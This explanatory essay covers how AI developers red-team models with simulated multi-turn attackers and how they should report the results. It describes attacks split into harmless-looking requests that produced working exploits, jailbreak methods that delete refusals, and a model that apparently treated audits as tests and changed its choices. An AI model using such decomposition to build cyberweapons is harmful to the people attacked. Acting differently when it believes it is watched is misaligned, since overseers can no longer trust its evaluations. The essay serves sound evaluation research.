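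Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a company called 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a cyberweapon. In ten other sessions, testers asked for small, harmless-looking pieces of work without ever telling the model their overall objective. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

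It is debatable whether Fable 5.1 failed in those four sessions, because a weaker model supplied the critical steps in each one and Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results without help. But the 6,700 unsuccessful prompts could not rule out a strategy they did not include.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same caution to a test in which the model could cheat on very difficult hacking tasks. Astra never cheated, but the card warns that this doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

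### Could real attackers copy an unrealistic attack?

There is good reason to fix whatever a simulation finds, even if the simulated attacker is unrealistic, because real attackers can copy the attack or run the same software. GPT-Red has advantages that no customer has, but once it has found a text that works, anyone can paste it.

The success rate can also change after deployment because attackers copy each other. Suppose an expert posts an attack on bot A online, and a tenth of casual attempts start using it, with a 50% success rate. The casual attackers' overall success rate rises from 1% to 5.9%, and the rate across all attempts rises from 2.4% to 6.8%, although nobody has become more skilled. Even a test that perfectly represented last month's customers would not have predicted this increase.

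The argument is weaker when the attack succeeded by doing something the real service doesn't allow, such as deleting the model's refusals from the conversation, as Crescendo does, or sending hundreds of messages, as X-Teaming may. Even an attack that consists only of text doesn't always work a second time, as the replays in Security Arena showed.

To check whether customers could copy a successful attack, a tester can replay the conversation several times through the shop's public chat window, with the usual account limits on. If the attack works again, copying is a practical risk. If it fails, the weakness may still exist, but customers can't exploit it by copying that conversation.

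Nor does the argument turn a simulated success rate into a forecast. Criminals could run X-Teaming, but that doesn't tell us how many will.

### What developers report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, already included tests on difficult examples from real use, which resemble the hardest real conversations, not the average one. The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, adds two kinds of test in which the conversation develops in response to the model's replies.

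One test uses adaptive attackers that OpenAI derived from internal red-teaming and kept out of Astra's training. The results show how often Astra withstands every attack as the number of attempts grows. The other test simulates users in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI calls these users "realistic, yet adversarial" and warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

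The card also reports a test that replays fixed prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier models. OpenAI points out that this makes the earlier models look worse, so part of Astra's advantage on that test comes from how the prompts were chosen.

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's persona, objectives and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. A new set of tests on influence operations, for example, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic tells readers not to compare scores across types of harm, because each type has its own scoring guide.

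The same simulated users can produce very different results depending on how the target is set up. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had no standing instructions, and in 94% with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's website. Neither figure includes the finished product's other safeguards. OpenAI ran its safety tests for GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings because most use happens there, which makes the target representative of ordinary use even when the simulated user isn't.

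The two companies' multi-turn scores also have different denominators. In its mental health tests, OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies, while Anthropic reports a share of whole conversations. If half of ten-turn conversations contain exactly one harmful reply and the rest contain none, 95% of the messages are safe but only 50% of the conversations are. The two companies' scores could therefore differ even if their models were equally safe.

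Neither company's description of these tests compares the simulated users with real ones. At Anthropic, experts write the users' descriptions and review the finished conversations, but the published findings of that review cover Claude's behaviour, not whether the users were believable. The same card reports another test, in which a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored high enough at running influence campaigns to suggest a risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the people the model was trying to influence were simulated. Results from simulated attackers deserve similar caution when a developer uses them to predict failures in real use.

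Developers' reports on test awareness have a related gap. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) criticises the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the automated audit conversations, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. According to the post, the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the other scores are too high or too low.

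Official guidance has not produced a common format. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently. Organisations choose their own threat models, attempt limits and judges. The survey cites the European Union's AI Act and guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, as reasons to want evidence that outsiders can interpret. That aim is much more general than a rule about simulated attackers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

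### What a report should state

So far, researchers have mostly made recommendations about judges and budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's error rates reported separately for each target and each attack method. Wan and colleagues want the judge's instructions, version and scoring threshold reported, and suggest checking comparisons with more than one judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. A multi-turn attacker needs a fuller description, because its instructions and its freedom to reset the conversation can affect the result as much as the target does. The table lists the minimum to report, using the refund bot as an example.

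| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker population | Whom the attacker represents, with separate results for each type | Customers with expired orders who lie to get a refund |
| Instructions | The attacker model's version and full instructions, including any examples | A goal, a persona and no suggested tactics |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns after each turn | The bot's reply, but no score from the judge |
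| Budgets | Turns, retries and separate conversations per goal | Five turns, no retries, up to three chats |
| Resets | Whether the attacker can delete messages or start again, and what the target remembers | New chats allowed, and the bot remembers nothing |
| Stopping rule | What ends a conversation, and whether the attacker can give up | A payment, the fifth turn or the customer leaving |
| Judge | The definition of harm, the scoring threshold and the error rates | A program that checks the shop's payment records |
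| Human comparison | Which behaviours were compared with which people, or that nobody made a comparison | How often customers leave after a refusal, from 500 of the shop's own chats |

If the instructions are too dangerous to publish, the developer can still describe them in general terms and let an outside evaluator read them in full.

Developers should also keep the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not correct a flawed comparison because the original data were not detailed enough, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. If developers recorded separate results for each goal, attempt and type of attacker, a shop whose customers differ from those the tester assumed could recalculate the success rate with its own weights.
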